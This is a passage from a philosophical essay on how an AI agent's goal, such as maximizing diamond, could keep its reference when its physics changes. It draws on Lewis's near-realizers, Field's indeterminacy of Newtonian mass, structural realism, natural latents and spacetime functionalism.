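In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth hopes that most human concepts are natural enough for a capable AI to represent them, or at least for a short translation to exist. He puts the chance that this is basically wrong at about 10 to 20 percent. In that case, a faithful translation of a word might be too long to fit inside the AI, even though an ideal reasoner could produce it.

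Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose more pessimistic view Wentworth was describing, replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they depend on the thinker's own workings, as "easy to understand" does, and he thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. If he is right, diamond is one of the easier goals, and success with it would be weak evidence about the harder ones.

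### Physics that may already be settled

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll argues that we already know the physical laws underlying everyday life. If he is right, programmers could avoid most of this difficulty, because an anchor written in the vocabulary of physics might be safe for everyday things such as diamonds.

Carroll's argument concerns the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. Physicists treat it as an effective field theory, which describes what happens up to a certain energy without specifying what happens above it. Such a theory comes with its own limits of validity. Carroll argues that once experiments have confirmed it within some range of energies and interaction strengths, we can be confident that it will stay accurate there. Experiments have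 already covered the energies that matter to chemistry, biology and technology.

The argument also covers undiscovered particles. Such a particle could affect a diamond only by interacting with the electrons or nuclei inside it. In quantum field theory, any such interaction is related to a process in which collisions between ordinary particles produce the new one. Experiments should therefore have detected the particle, unless it is too heavy to produce or interacts too weakly to make a difference to everyday matter.

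Carroll does not claim that physics is complete. The Core Theory doesn't account for dark matter, and he excludes black holes and the early universe from his argument. He also discusses loopholes, such as the possibility that the quantum field theory framework itself fails.

Chemists in 1900 could not have made this argument, because they could not tell from their theory where it would break down. The modern definition of diamond, with six-proton nuclei and shared electrons, is more secure. A future theory may explain what electrons are, but on Carroll's view its predictions of how they behave in a diamond will have to match those of the Core Theory.

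A program with an accurate theory can still look for things in the wrong place. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) gives the example of phonons, the units in which sound travels through a crystal. They behave like massless fields and obey a symmetry like the one in Einstein's special relativity. The crystal itself is made of vibrating atoms and has neither the fields nor the symmetry. Electrons might likewise be absent from the basic ingredients of a future theory, and a rule that searched for them there would return zero, as AIXI-atomic's rule did for nuclei.

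But when physicists know the fuller theory, they can use it to calculate the numbers in the effective theory, a procedure called matching. An agent that discovered what lies beneath the Core Theory could use matching to find the patterns that behave as electrons and nuclei, and then count diamonds as before. Matching comes closer to a procedure for rebinding than anything in Arbital's articles, though it covers only physical terms and requires the new theory to reproduce the old one at low energies.

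Carroll also assumes in his title that the everyday world supervenes on quantum fields, meaning that everyday things could not differ unless the fields did. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) questions whether the large always depends on the small in this way. Physicists relate descriptions at different scales using a mathematical procedure called the renormalization group. Adlam argues that the procedure can be run in either direction except at certain special points, which at least allows for theories in which large-scale facts do not depend on small-scale ones. An agent in such a world could not assume that a complete description at the smallest scale settles how much diamond there is, though the Core Theory's predictions about diamonds could still be correct.

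A definition in terms of nuclei and electrons is a serious alternative to Chalmers's base for a goal about ordinary matter, provided the agent looks for them at the right level. It would not help with a goal about experience if Chalmers is right about Mary in the black-and-white room.

### Preferences about events

Abram Demski rejects the assumption that an agent needs a complete description of the world. His essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticizes a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, a possible world is a complete arrangement of some basic physical stuff, and an agent's goal is a computable function that assigns a number to each world. If the agent cares about beauty and the world is made of quarks, the function has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks.

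Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. In a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, the agent assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "there is a diamond in the drawer". Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from its experience. There need not be any complete worlds underneath, and it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. The agent's values have to fit together in a certain way. If A and B cannot both happen, then:

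V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The value of an event is therefore an average of the values of the more specific events it covers, weighted by their probabilities.

This makes evaluation easier for a limited agent. Demski imagines one that gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program reading an endless history in which the agent never presses the button would never finish, so no program can compute the score of every complete history. But the agent only needs a probability that it will press the button. If that probability is 0.75, the expected score is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, and the agent can revise that estimate every day.

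The framework does less to solve the rebinding problem. Suppose an agent values a ton of diamond at 10 and then learns that carbon comes in different isotopes. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being ordinary carbon and 0.1 to it being carbon-14. The agent could value both kinds at 10, or it could value ordinary diamond at 11 and carbon-14 diamond at 1, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. The equation permits either choice, but in the second case the agent would have almost no interest in making carbon-14 diamond.

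In a critical review posted with Demski's essay, the reviewer agrees that ontology is a real problem for reductive utility but finds only a hint of a solution in Demski's alternative. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent states its events and how observations change their values. The reviewer adds that giving up utility functions may be unnecessary, because another framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping them. Chalmers's base could supply the language for Demski's events without requiring the agent to write out a complete scenario. The agent would still need a way to tell which events described in that language involve diamond.

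## Role descriptions taken from a theory that turns out false

A role can connect an agent's goal to the world only if something plays it. Roles come from theories, and when a theory is false, nothing may satisfy its Ramsey sentence. The toy theory of mass, for example, required a fixed quantity that always gives the force when multiplied by the acceleration. According to special relativity, no such quantity exists, because a body becomes harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light. If we read the theory strictly, "mass" refers to nothing, so an agent whose goal is to collect a ton of it has nothing to collect.

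That verdict seems too harsh. For a car on a highway, the toy theory's value for the force is off by only about one part in a hundred trillion, and something about the car still explains why it is hard to push.

### Near-realizers

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares a theory to a detective's account of a murder. The detective calls the three unknown conspirators X, Y and Z and describes in detail what each of them did. The story fits Plum, Peacock and Mustard, except that Y went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective said 11:17. Strictly, the story is true of nobody. But one wrong time would not persuade anyone that X, Y and Z never existed, and Lewis concludes that the names still refer to Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

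Lewis calls the three of them a near-realization of the story. He amends his rule so that a theory's terms name whatever comes nearest to playing the roles, provided that it is near enough and nearer than any other candidate. If nothing is near enough, or if two candidates tie for nearest, the terms name nothing. Lewis mostly sets this complication aside for simplicity.

The rule needs a measure of nearness, which Lewis admitted is hard to analyze. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he suggested avoiding the problem by finding a weaker theory that all and only the near-realizers satisfy, and using that as the definition. For common-sense psychology, the weaker theory would require only that most of the familiar claims about the mind are true. With three claims A, B and C, it would be "A and B, or A and C, or B and C".

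Whether something satisfies most of a description depends on how the description is divided into clauses. Suppose the description of water has three clauses: it is clear, it is drinkable and it falls as rain. Vodka satisfies the first two, which is most of them. If "clear and drinkable" is a single clause, vodka satisfies only one of two and no longer qualifies. Some clauses also matter more than others, but a count weights them all equally.

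Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. He argues that this normally does no harm to reference. This is probably because the same thing usually fits best under every sensible choice of assumptions. For example, H2O fits the definition of water better than anything else in our lakes, whichever beliefs about water the definition includes.

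Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, took a similar view of the everyday theory of color. He held that something that plays the role of red imperfectly may still deserve the name quite well. He would give up some common opinions about colors but not others. For example, if a theory implied that colors vanish when the lights go out, he would doubt that it was about colors. Lewis accepted that there is no sharp line between the opinions he could give up and those he couldn't, and thought this indecision harmless within limits.

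An agent may go beyond those limits for the same reason that it might accumulate moissanite instead of diamond. If its definition of water includes vodka, and vodka takes fewer resources to make, it will make vodka instead of water.

Programmers would also have to decide which version of a theory to take the role description from once scientists have revised it. Lewis considered two answers. If they use the current version, the meaning of "electron" changes with every correction, although nobody notices and communication doesn't suffer. If they use the original version, the meaning stays the same, but historians of physics know more than physicists about what "electron" means. He thought both positions were defensible, though each had drawbacks, and didn't choose between them.

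A goal is safer if the agent always returns to the original description when it looks for a match. If it instead starts each match from the description it found last time, each step may be small, but ten could take it a long way from what the programmers wanted. Returning to the original prevents this drift, though the agent may have to accept a poorer fit as its physics changes.

### Newtonian mass

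The two candidates for Newton's "mass" are the standard example of a tie. A body's rest mass *m* is the mass it has for an observer who moves along with it. Its relativistic mass *M* grows with its speed *v*:

*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the two are almost equal, so nothing that Newtonian physicists did with slow bodies could have favored one over the other. At high speeds, each candidate keeps some of what Newtonians believed about mass and loses the rest:

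| Newtonian belief | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Mass is the same for all observers | True | False |
| The masses of the particles in a closed system always add up to the same total | False | True |
| Force is mass times acceleration | False | True only if the force is at right angles to the motion |

The philosopher Hartry Field discussed the Newtonian word "mass" in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the word did not determinately refer to either relativistic mass or rest mass, and that we should see it as "partially referring" to both. A natural extension is to count a Newtonian sentence as true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "This brick has more mass than that feather" is then true. "Momentum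 is mass times velocity" and "mass is the same for all observers" are neither true nor false, because each is true on only one reading. But joining these two sentences with "and" produces a false sentence, since one half is false on each reading.

In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field finds the same pattern earlier in history. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" could have meant either "more massive than" or "weighing more than". A three-kilogram rock on the moon has more mass than a one-kilogram brick on Earth but weighs half as much. Field thinks there is no fact about whether the rock was "heavier" in the old sense. Some philosophers would reply that there is a fact but nobody can discover it, a view Field finds beyond belief.

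Field suspects that current physics contains such terms too. Physicists expect a future theory of quantum gravity to replace the quantities that Einstein used to describe the curvature of space-time, such as the Ricci tensor. Field doubts that "the Ricci tensor" straightforwardly refers to something, but he also doubts that it straightforwardly refers to nothing. A programmer who uses the best physics available may therefore write an ambiguous goal and have no way to notice.

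After 1972, Lewis changed his mind about what a term refers to when two candidates come equally close to fitting its role description. By *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he held that the term refers equally to both, and he cited Field's example. He called this moderate indeterminacy because the rival readings have much in common, unlike the arbitrary ones in Newman's objection.

Speakers can tolerate this ambiguity, but an agent has to choose what to do. Take two particles, each with a rest mass of one kilogram, moving at 0.6 of the speed of light. The square root in the formula is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so each particle has a relativistic mass of 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms. The pair's mass is therefore 2.5 kilograms if "mass" means relativistic mass and 2 kilograms if it means rest mass. The goal of maximizing mass can be read in the same two ways, and each reading calls for different plans. If mass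 is relativistic mass, the agent can increase it by making things go faster. If the agent also measures speed relative to itself, it can increase the mass of almost everything else by accelerating itself. If mass is rest mass, neither plan helps, and the agent should look for ways to turn energy into new particles.

One cautious policy is to prefer a plan only if it does better on both readings. The energy that brings the two particles up to speed could in principle create half a kilogram of new particles at rest instead. The total would then be 2.5 kilograms on either reading, so the agent would have no objection to that plan. But the policy leaves many choices open, such as whether to spend effort on speeding things up when creating matter is too difficult.

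Another option is to break the tie. Counting the beliefs in the table would favor relativistic mass, yet most physicists today use "mass" for rest mass. According to the physicist Matt Strassler, relativistic mass is appealing because it seems, at first, to leave Newton's equations unchanged. Lewis's requirement that referents be natural might favor rest mass, which doesn't depend on who is measuring. In *Putnam's Paradox*, naturalness comes in degrees, and the best interpretation balances it against how much of the theory comes out true. Lewis evidently didn't think this settles Field's case, since he still used it as his example of a tie.

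### Equations that outlived the ether

A near-realizer is a plausible referent only if much of the old role survives, and philosophers disagree about how much usually does. The best case is the theory of light. In the early nineteenth century, Fresnel treated light as vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid that was supposed to fill all of space, and worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light that strikes a pane of glass head-on, his equations reduce to:

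reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.5, and the formula ignores a possible change of sign. The ratio is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Since the energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude, the surface reflects about 4 percent of the light. Physicists later replaced the elastic solid with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field but kept the equations. The amplitude, which Fresnel took to describe the motion of the ether, is now the strength of a field.

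The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) credits John Worrall with bringing this case into the current debate in 1989. Worrall argued that Maxwell's theory kept more of Fresnel's theory than its successful predictions, but not all of it. He wrote that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content", and took this as support for structural realism.

A Ramsey sentence can express the part of the role description that survived. "There is a quantity that oscillates at right angles to the path of the light, and a glass surface reflects a fifth of its amplitude" is true on both Fresnel's theory and Maxwell's. An agent from 1830 with the goal of stopping the ether's vibrations in a room could still make sense of that goal under Maxwell's theory, and would black out the windows. If its goal had been to collect a jar of ether, it could not have achieved it,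 because that goal relied on the part of the role that nothing plays.

Phlogiston is the usual example of a term with no near-realizer, but some of its structure survived too. Chemists who believed in phlogiston held that burning, breathing and the rusting of metals are the same kind of process, and that smelting an ore reverses it. Both claims are also part of Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen. The agent that had to remove the phlogiston from a room had nothing to do, but a goal of returning the phlogiston to a rusty nail can still be pursued, because the phlogiston chemists would have done this by heating the rust with charcoal, which does turn it back into iron. Whether a goal can still be pursued after its theory turns out false can therefore depend on which part of the role it uses.

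The caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid, and the ether theory were both false, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both correctly predicted new phenomena. Programmers therefore cannot assume that a term refers to something just because the theory that uses it works.

Some realists argue that the old terms did refer to something real. Psillos holds that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg argued that it referred to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce the word. Larry Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial, because everything has some cause. By that standard, Aristotle was talking about curved space-time when he discussed the natural motion of bodies. An agent that interpreted its goal this way would never find that the goal referred to nothing, but the goal might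 refer to something its programmers would never have recognized as what they wanted.

One problem with Worrall's view, as James Ladyman points out, is that a Ramsey sentence is about the same things as the original theory, though it refers to them by description. If there is no elastic solid, a Ramsey sentence that includes the solid's properties is as false as Fresnel's theory was. Someone has to remove those properties first, and Fresnel could not tell which ones to remove. Another problem is that Fresnel's equations are unusual in having survived intact. More often an old equation survives only as an approximation under certain conditions, as Newton's laws do for slow bodies. The surviving structure then describes only familiar cases, and a powerful agent may act outside them.

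De Haro Ollé (2020), in *On Inter-Theoretic Relations and Scientific Realism*, looks for continuity instead in the things a term applies to. On this view, a well-confirmed theory justifies beliefs about which things exist but not, in general, beliefs about what they are like. This suits a goal such as making diamonds, where the agent has to pick out the right objects but doesn't have to be right about their nature. It doesn't help when the theories disagree about which objects the term covers, as they may with carbon-14.

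### Three tests of the diamond sentence

The Ramsey sentence for diamond replaced carbon atoms, electrons, protons and neutrons with Ws, Xs, Ys and Zs, with six Xs and six Ys to each W. Accepting near-realizers, which fit this description only approximately, changes how well the sentence identifies diamond in different universes.

In a universe of indivisible atoms, nothing fits the role exactly, but Lewis's amended rule allows a search for the nearest fit. The remaining clauses require Ws to bind to each other, four around each one, in a tetrahedral pattern. Carbon atoms in a diamond do this, but so do the atoms in crystals of silicon and germanium. Only the clauses containing sixes distinguished carbon from these elements, and those clauses fail. Under the 1972 rule, "carbon" would name nothing because the three elements tie. Under the 1984 rule, it would refer to all three, and the agent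 could fill its quota of diamond with silicon, which is much more common.

The extra clause, which requires the charcoal in a certain drawer to consist mostly of Ws, breaks the tie because charcoal is not made of silicon. When the science is wrong, this clause is the most useful part of the description, even though it is the least scientific.

In a universe with nuclei, the sentence fits exactly, and carbon-14 counts as carbon. The older chemist's description, which relied on charcoal, graphite, diamond and the four bonds, perfectly fits both the element carbon and the isotope carbon-12, which makes up about 99 percent of the carbon in all three materials. No measure of nearness can therefore decide between them. Chemists chose to classify atoms by the number of protons, which makes every isotope with six protons carbon, but the earlier description did not require this.

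The choice would affect what the agent does. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a diamond adds to the total only if it and its four neighbors are all carbon-12, which holds for about 0.989⁵, or 95 percent, of the atoms in an ordinary diamond. The agent could then gain 5 percent by taking diamonds apart and rebuilding them without the other isotopes, which would seem a strange waste to anyone who just wanted diamonds. If every isotope counts, the agent could make diamonds from carbon-14, which decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so they would slowly stop being diamonds. The programmers may want a rule about how long a diamond has to last, which neither description contains.

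The sentence fits quantum field theory poorly in several places. Electrons are identical excitations of a single field, and in a crystal their states spread over many atoms, so there is no fact about which six belong to a given W. Protons and neutrons are also not basic. But the nucleus has a definite electric charge of six units, and there is a high density of electrons between neighboring nuclei. The nuclei stray from their positions by only a few percent of the distance between them, so the tetrahedral arrangement still holds. If "six Ys" can mean "six units of a certain charge", the sentence has a near-realizer with no obvious rival. This is a much better result than in the universe of indivisible atoms, even though quantum fields are further from common sense.

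The size of the change in physics is therefore a poor guide to how well a description will work. The agent also needs to know which clauses have failed and whether the remaining ones still exclude the rivals. All three universes contain space, so none tests what happens to a tetrahedron in a universe without space.

### Rescuing the utility function

A theory of reference identifies what "diamond" comes closest to naming, but does not explain why the agent should care about something that only nearly fits the role description. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky treats this as a question about values. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, as they might want their friends to be happy. They then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and imagining particles in motion gives them no warm feelings.

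People who value warmth and learn that heat is the motion of particles could despair that the universe contains no real heat, or they could conclude that warm things were made of moving particles all along and go on valuing warmth as before. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He holds that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. He regards this as a norm, and thinks that "there is really no such thing as heat" also expresses a norm, namely that heat can be valuable only if it is basic to physics.

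Yudkowsky admits that coherence alone does not require the rescue. Someone who has erased every feeling about warmth and doesn't want those feelings back is as consistent as someone who values the motion of particles. A confused person who wants only to stop being confused could become either. He therefore appeals to what such a person already finds sensible, and suggests that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

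That argument can persuade only someone who is still undecided. It would have no effect on AIXI-atomic, whose program has a fixed rule for counting indivisible carbon atoms and leaves nothing unresolved. The programmers have to accept the norm themselves and build it into the agent before it runs.

The norm also helps decide which clauses matter. Suppose the people who valued warmth had believed in caloric and had come to think that this fluid was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, they could look for whatever is most like a caloric fluid, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. He thinks they should instead return to the plain sense of warmth they had before the theory and attach it to the motion of particles. Clauses that predate the mistake should take priority over those that came from it. In the universe of indivisible atoms, this favors the charcoal in the drawer over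 the count of protons.

People can go back in this way because they still have their older feelings. An agent that defines heat only as a quantity of caloric has nothing to go back to, so its programmers would have to give it a record of what the definition was based on, such as the samples they had in mind and what they wanted those samples for.

Yudkowsky does not settle how far back to go. People may have reached some of their best moral principles partly through factual errors. For example, he suggests that the belief that all sapient beings should have rights may owe something to the belief that God created all souls equal. Discarding everything with a mistake in its history might mean discarding the belief in those rights too. The norm also does not apply neatly when one word covers two things. If people had valued both the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire, they might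 keep valuing both after learning that the two differ, or the discovery might change how they feel.

To help settle some of these cases, he suggests asking what someone would value if they had always known the truth and nobody had told them to be upset by it. A jeweler who had grown up knowing about isotopes would probably not care whether a diamond contained a little carbon-13. Someone who had grown up with relativity and wanted a lot of matter would hardly be satisfied with the same matter moving faster. The test relies on guessing what people would think, but in both cases it gives the answer most people would expect.

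### Natural latents

All these repairs begin after a theory has failed. It would be better to know in advance which concepts will have a counterpart in the next theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some part of the world but explain them differently. Each agent's model contains latent variables, quantities the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

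For example, let *X*₁ be a long record of how a ball responds to pushes on Monday, and *X*₂ a similar record from Tuesday. Alice is a Newtonian, and her latent variable Λ is the ball's mass. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two records are independent. Once Alice knows the mass, Monday's record tells her nothing more about Tuesday's.
- **Redundancy.** Each record is enough on its own to determine Λ. Alice can work out the mass from Monday's pushes or from Tuesday's.

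Bob may use any latent variables that also satisfy mediation for the same two records. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If it is, anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could calculate the mass, even if Bob had never heard of mass.

If Bob's variables left open whether the mass was one kilogram or two, there would be some chance that Monday's record indicated one kilogram and Tuesday's two, because the records are independent given those variables. But the two records always indicate the same mass, so Bob's variables must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either record alone as his latent variable, because each satisfies mediation. A guarantee that covers every possible Bob therefore requires Alice's latent to be calculable from each record separately, which is the redundancy condition.

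The result also holds approximately, which matters because real measurements are never perfect. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the more common side in each batch. The more common side in the second batch almost always predicts the more common side in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

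Temperature is one of the paper's examples. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any sizable portion of it, and portions far enough apart are otherwise nearly independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, which had to keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopted quantum theory. If its new model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains what the portions have in common, temperature must be recoverable from that model. The kind of crystal in a stone might qualify too, since a chip from either end is enough to identify it.

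The guarantee has limits, some of which Wentworth and Lorell state. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The two agents must also agree on how to divide their observations into parts. The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, so someone still has to work out which of Bob's variables to use and how to combine them.

A translation also carries over information without specifying which parts to value. The proportion of carbon-13 is usually about the same at both ends of a diamond, so it could belong to the natural latent along with the type of crystal. Both would carry over to the new model, and the agent would still have to decide whether the isotopes matter.

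The theorem's most serious limitation is its assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, because scientists usually adopt a new theory when it predicts something different. The theorem still applies if they agree about only some observations, but its guarantee then covers only those. If Bob believes in relativity, he and Alice agree about a slow-moving ball, and she can recover its mass from his model. Rest mass and relativistic mass are practically equal for such a ball, so either works as the translation. At 0.6 of the speed of light, Alice's and Bob's predictions differ, so the theorem no longer applies when the agent has to choose between the two masses.

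## If space is not fundamental

In all three universes where the diamond sentence has been tried so far, things had distances and shapes, but a future theory might not include these at its basic level. Physicists are trying to combine general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, with quantum theory. *A-Relativity* (2026) lists string theory, loop quantum gravity and causal set theory as the most popular attempts, and *Beyond the Metric* (2026) reports that many such programs suggest that ordinary spacetime is not fundamental. None of these programs is a finished theory.

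Causal set theory starts with events that have no features of their own and a relation of causal precedence that holds between some of them. At this level, there is no fact about how much time separates two events. Lam and Wüthrich (2018), in *Spacetime is as spacetime does*, explain why there is no space either. The events that make up space at one moment would have to be simultaneous, so none could precede another. Since precedence is the theory's only relation, these events would have no relations to each other, and therefore no distances between them.

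Loop quantum gravity describes a network of nodes and links, which physicists can interpret as tiny units of volume and area. Linked nodes can correspond to places that are arbitrarily far apart in ordinary spacetime, as Yates points out in *Thinking About Spacetime*. The world would also be in a quantum superposition of many networks, and two nodes might be neighbors in one and not in another.

String theory has a space in which its strings move, but it may not determine the size of that space. If one dimension is a circle of radius *R*, a version of the theory with a circle of radius 1/*R* (in suitable units) predicts exactly the same observations. Many philosophers of physics conclude that neither radius is the real one. Ordinary space has a definite geometry, so on this view it can't be the space the strings move in.

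If a theory like this is true, the fundamental description lacks not only the particles a goal refers to but also any bonds, shapes or regions it mentions. De Blanc's agent would have no region to keep at the right temperature. An agent that searched the basic events or nodes for tetrahedra would find none, and might conclude that the universe had never contained a diamond.

### From color to space

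Spatial functionalism would prevent this. It holds that space is whatever plays the role of space in physics and in experience. In *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World* (2021), Chalmers introduces the view by comparing space with color. When scientists found that surfaces merely reflect light in complicated ways, Galileo concluded that colors exist only in the mind. Most people went on calling apples red, and they are right if "red" is defined, as Chalmers defines it, by what causes reddish experiences.

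Chalmers thinks our picture of space has gone through a similar change, in several steps. In experience, shapes seem to be absolute, and Newton's physics allowed them to be. In Einstein's physics, nothing is square in an absolute sense. A tabletop that is square for the people sitting around it is a rectangle for someone flying past at 0.6 times the speed of light, for whom it is 0.8 times as long in the direction of travel. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the basic space has three dimensions for every particle in the universe, and ordinary three-dimensional space is not basic. Chalmers thinks people are still right to say that tables are square.

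Chalmers argues that spatial words refer to classical properties if the world is classical, relativistic ones if it is relativistic, and computational ones if we have always lived in a computer simulation. These properties have little in common except the role they play, so if "square" applies correctly in all these cases, it must refer to whatever plays that role.

A thought experiment by Brad Thompson supports this even for Newtonian physics. On Doubled Earth, everything is twice as large as on Earth, including the people and their rulers. The inhabitants have the same kinds of experiences as we do, but they use "meter" for a length we would call two meters. "Meter" fails Chalmers's test for words that can stay in the base because it refers to different things for two speakers who are internally alike.

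The simulated world is the most disputed case. Chalmers argues that things around us could still be square if we lived in a simulation, though many people would deny it. He accepts that they would lack Edenic squareness, the absolute shape that experience seems to present, but relativity has already shown that nothing is square in that sense. Anyone who thinks that tables kept their shapes after Einstein is using a less demanding concept, and he argues that this concept also applies in a simulation.

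With that concept, truths about space become scrutable from a description that does not mention space:

1. Space is whatever plays the space role.
2. If the complete physical description P is true, then a certain complicated property Q plays the space role.
3. If P is true, this stone has Q.
4. So if P is true, this stone is in space.

An ideal reasoner could know each step a priori. The first step is a claim about the meaning of "space", and the second requires finding Q, which could be very difficult.

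### Distance in physics and in experience

The role of space has two parts. The first is in physics, where distance limits what can affect what. Chalmers defines distance using the principle that there is no action at a distance, which people usually treat as a claim about causes. The slogan he uses, "Distance is what there's no action at," goes back to Brian Cantwell Smith.

Suppose an agent knows only which of five things, A to E, affect each other directly: A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and E. A can affect E only through the other three. The agent can put the five in a row and work out that A and E are four steps apart without knowing where they are. If it also knew how strongly and quickly things affect each other, it might be able to recover lengths and angles.

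The slogan is too strict, since physics may allow some action at a distance. Chalmers accepts the weaker version that distance is what there is *less* action at. The slogan is also too broad, because it can apply to more than physical space. People talk about social space and cyberspace because these also have a kind of nearness that makes interaction easier. Two computers in the same room may communicate only through a server on another continent, so by this test they could count as far apart. Chalmers leaves open what else the definition needs to single out physical space.

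The other part is the role of space in experience. In a lecture, Chalmers defines one meter this way, as whatever normally causes experiences as of one meter. The definition can be used with any physics in which something causes our experiences.

Yates objects that a meter has no particular look. Two rods a meter apart look different depending on where the viewer stands and how everything is moving, so one would have to define all the spatial words together, by how whole situations look. Yates doubts that people have anything so complicated in mind when they think of a sphere. The definition would also imply that blind people mean something different by "sphere". To predict which basic properties cause which experiences, one would also need to find people's eyes and brains in the new physics, but everything we know about how these work is in spatial terms.

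That last problem is the most serious for an agent, because it would have to work out the physics of perception without space before it could look for diamonds. The distances inside a diamond are also far too small to see, so the agent would need physics anyway to get from visible lengths to atomic ones. For a goal about crystals, it is better to identify space by its role in physics.

### Dees, Knox, and Lam and Wüthrich

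Lewis defined mass and charge by their roles but never did the same for space. Dees (2021), in *Spacetime Functionalism*, shows why that would have been difficult for him. Lewis thought laws are regularities in how properties are arranged in space and time, so the arrangement has to come before the laws. Anyone who defines distance by its role in the laws has to reverse that order and treat facts about laws as basic.

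That is what Dees does. In his version, regions of spacetime are basic, but the distances between them are not. The basic facts about how regions are related have roughly this form:

L(φ(*r*₁) → ψ(*r*₂))

This means that, by physical necessity, if region *r*₁ has the character φ, region *r*₂ has the character ψ. Dees observes that a nuclear explosion in his coffee mug would harm him much more than one on the moon. He thinks the mug is closer *because* of facts like this, whereas most people would say the explosion in the mug would harm him more because the mug is closer.

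Dees argues that basic distances would be redundant. If we know how far two people are from each of four landmarks that don't lie in one plane, we can calculate how far they are from each other, so that distance does not have to be a separate basic fact. He also argues from the triangle inequality. If A is one meter from B and B is one meter from C, A cannot be twenty meters from C. Someone who treats distances as basic has to add the inequality as an extra rule, whereas Dees thinks it follows from the facts about laws.

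According to Dees, if the region next to you contained a nuclear explosion but interacted with everything as if it were light-years away, the explosion would in fact be light-years away. Similarly, atoms that interact in every way as if they formed a tetrahedron do form one. Dees's claim is about what space is, while Chalmers's is about what spatial words mean, and one could accept either without the other. A goal stated in words depends more directly on Chalmers's claim, but Dees gives a clearer idea of what an agent could use to reconstruct space.

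Eleanor Knox's account is about the physicist's concept of spacetime, not the everyday concept of space. In her definition, quoted in *Two Dogmas of Dynamicism* (2020), whatever defines a structure of local inertial frames plays the spacetime role. An inertial frame is a coordinate system in which objects move in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on them, and in which the laws of physics take an especially simple form. In general relativity, the metric field, which also determines lengths and angles, plays this role. Knox's *Spacetime Structuralism or Spacetime Functionalism?* (2023), a 2014 draft that she archived after changing her views, adds that whatever plays the role must interact with everything else in physics in a uniform way. That would exclude cyberspace, since the layout of a computer network doesn't affect how a stone falls.

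David Baker argues in *Knox's inertial spacetime functionalism (and a better alternative)* that Knox's definition of spacetime is circular, because applying it requires already knowing which coordinate systems count as reference frames. An agent that still had some spatial concepts could use the definition anyway, but an agent that had just adopted causal set theory would have no spatial concepts to start from.

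Lam and Wüthrich apply functionalism to quantum gravity. They first define a spatial feature, such as being in a certain place, by its role, and then explain how the theory's non-spatial ingredients can fill that role. They look for what fills the role among the basic ingredients and their collective behavior, whereas Knox accepts something at a higher level without explaining where it comes from. Lam and Wüthrich also think a theory has to recover only those features of spacetime that matter for producing evidence. In loop quantum gravity, for example, they propose that some networks have properties that come close to playing the roles of location, area and volume. In these networks, linked nodes rarely correspond to distant places.

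Margoni and Oriti (2024), in *The emergence of spacetime*, accept that functionalism is workable in quantum gravity but consider it unsettled how much it contributes. One could suspect that physicists do all the hard work in the second step and would do it without philosophy. Lam and Wüthrich (2020), in *Spacetime functionalism from a realist perspective*, reply in effect that functionalism is part of that physical work, not an interpretation added afterward. For an agent, the first step is clearly useful because a goal has to specify what the agent should look for in its new theory.

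### Do we grasp space directly?

Spatial words, unlike "water", seem transparent. Anyone who understands "sphere" knows that every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its center, and this seems to be what a sphere is. Yates agrees that spatial concepts seem transparent. If they are, something that merely plays the role of space might be an imitation of space.

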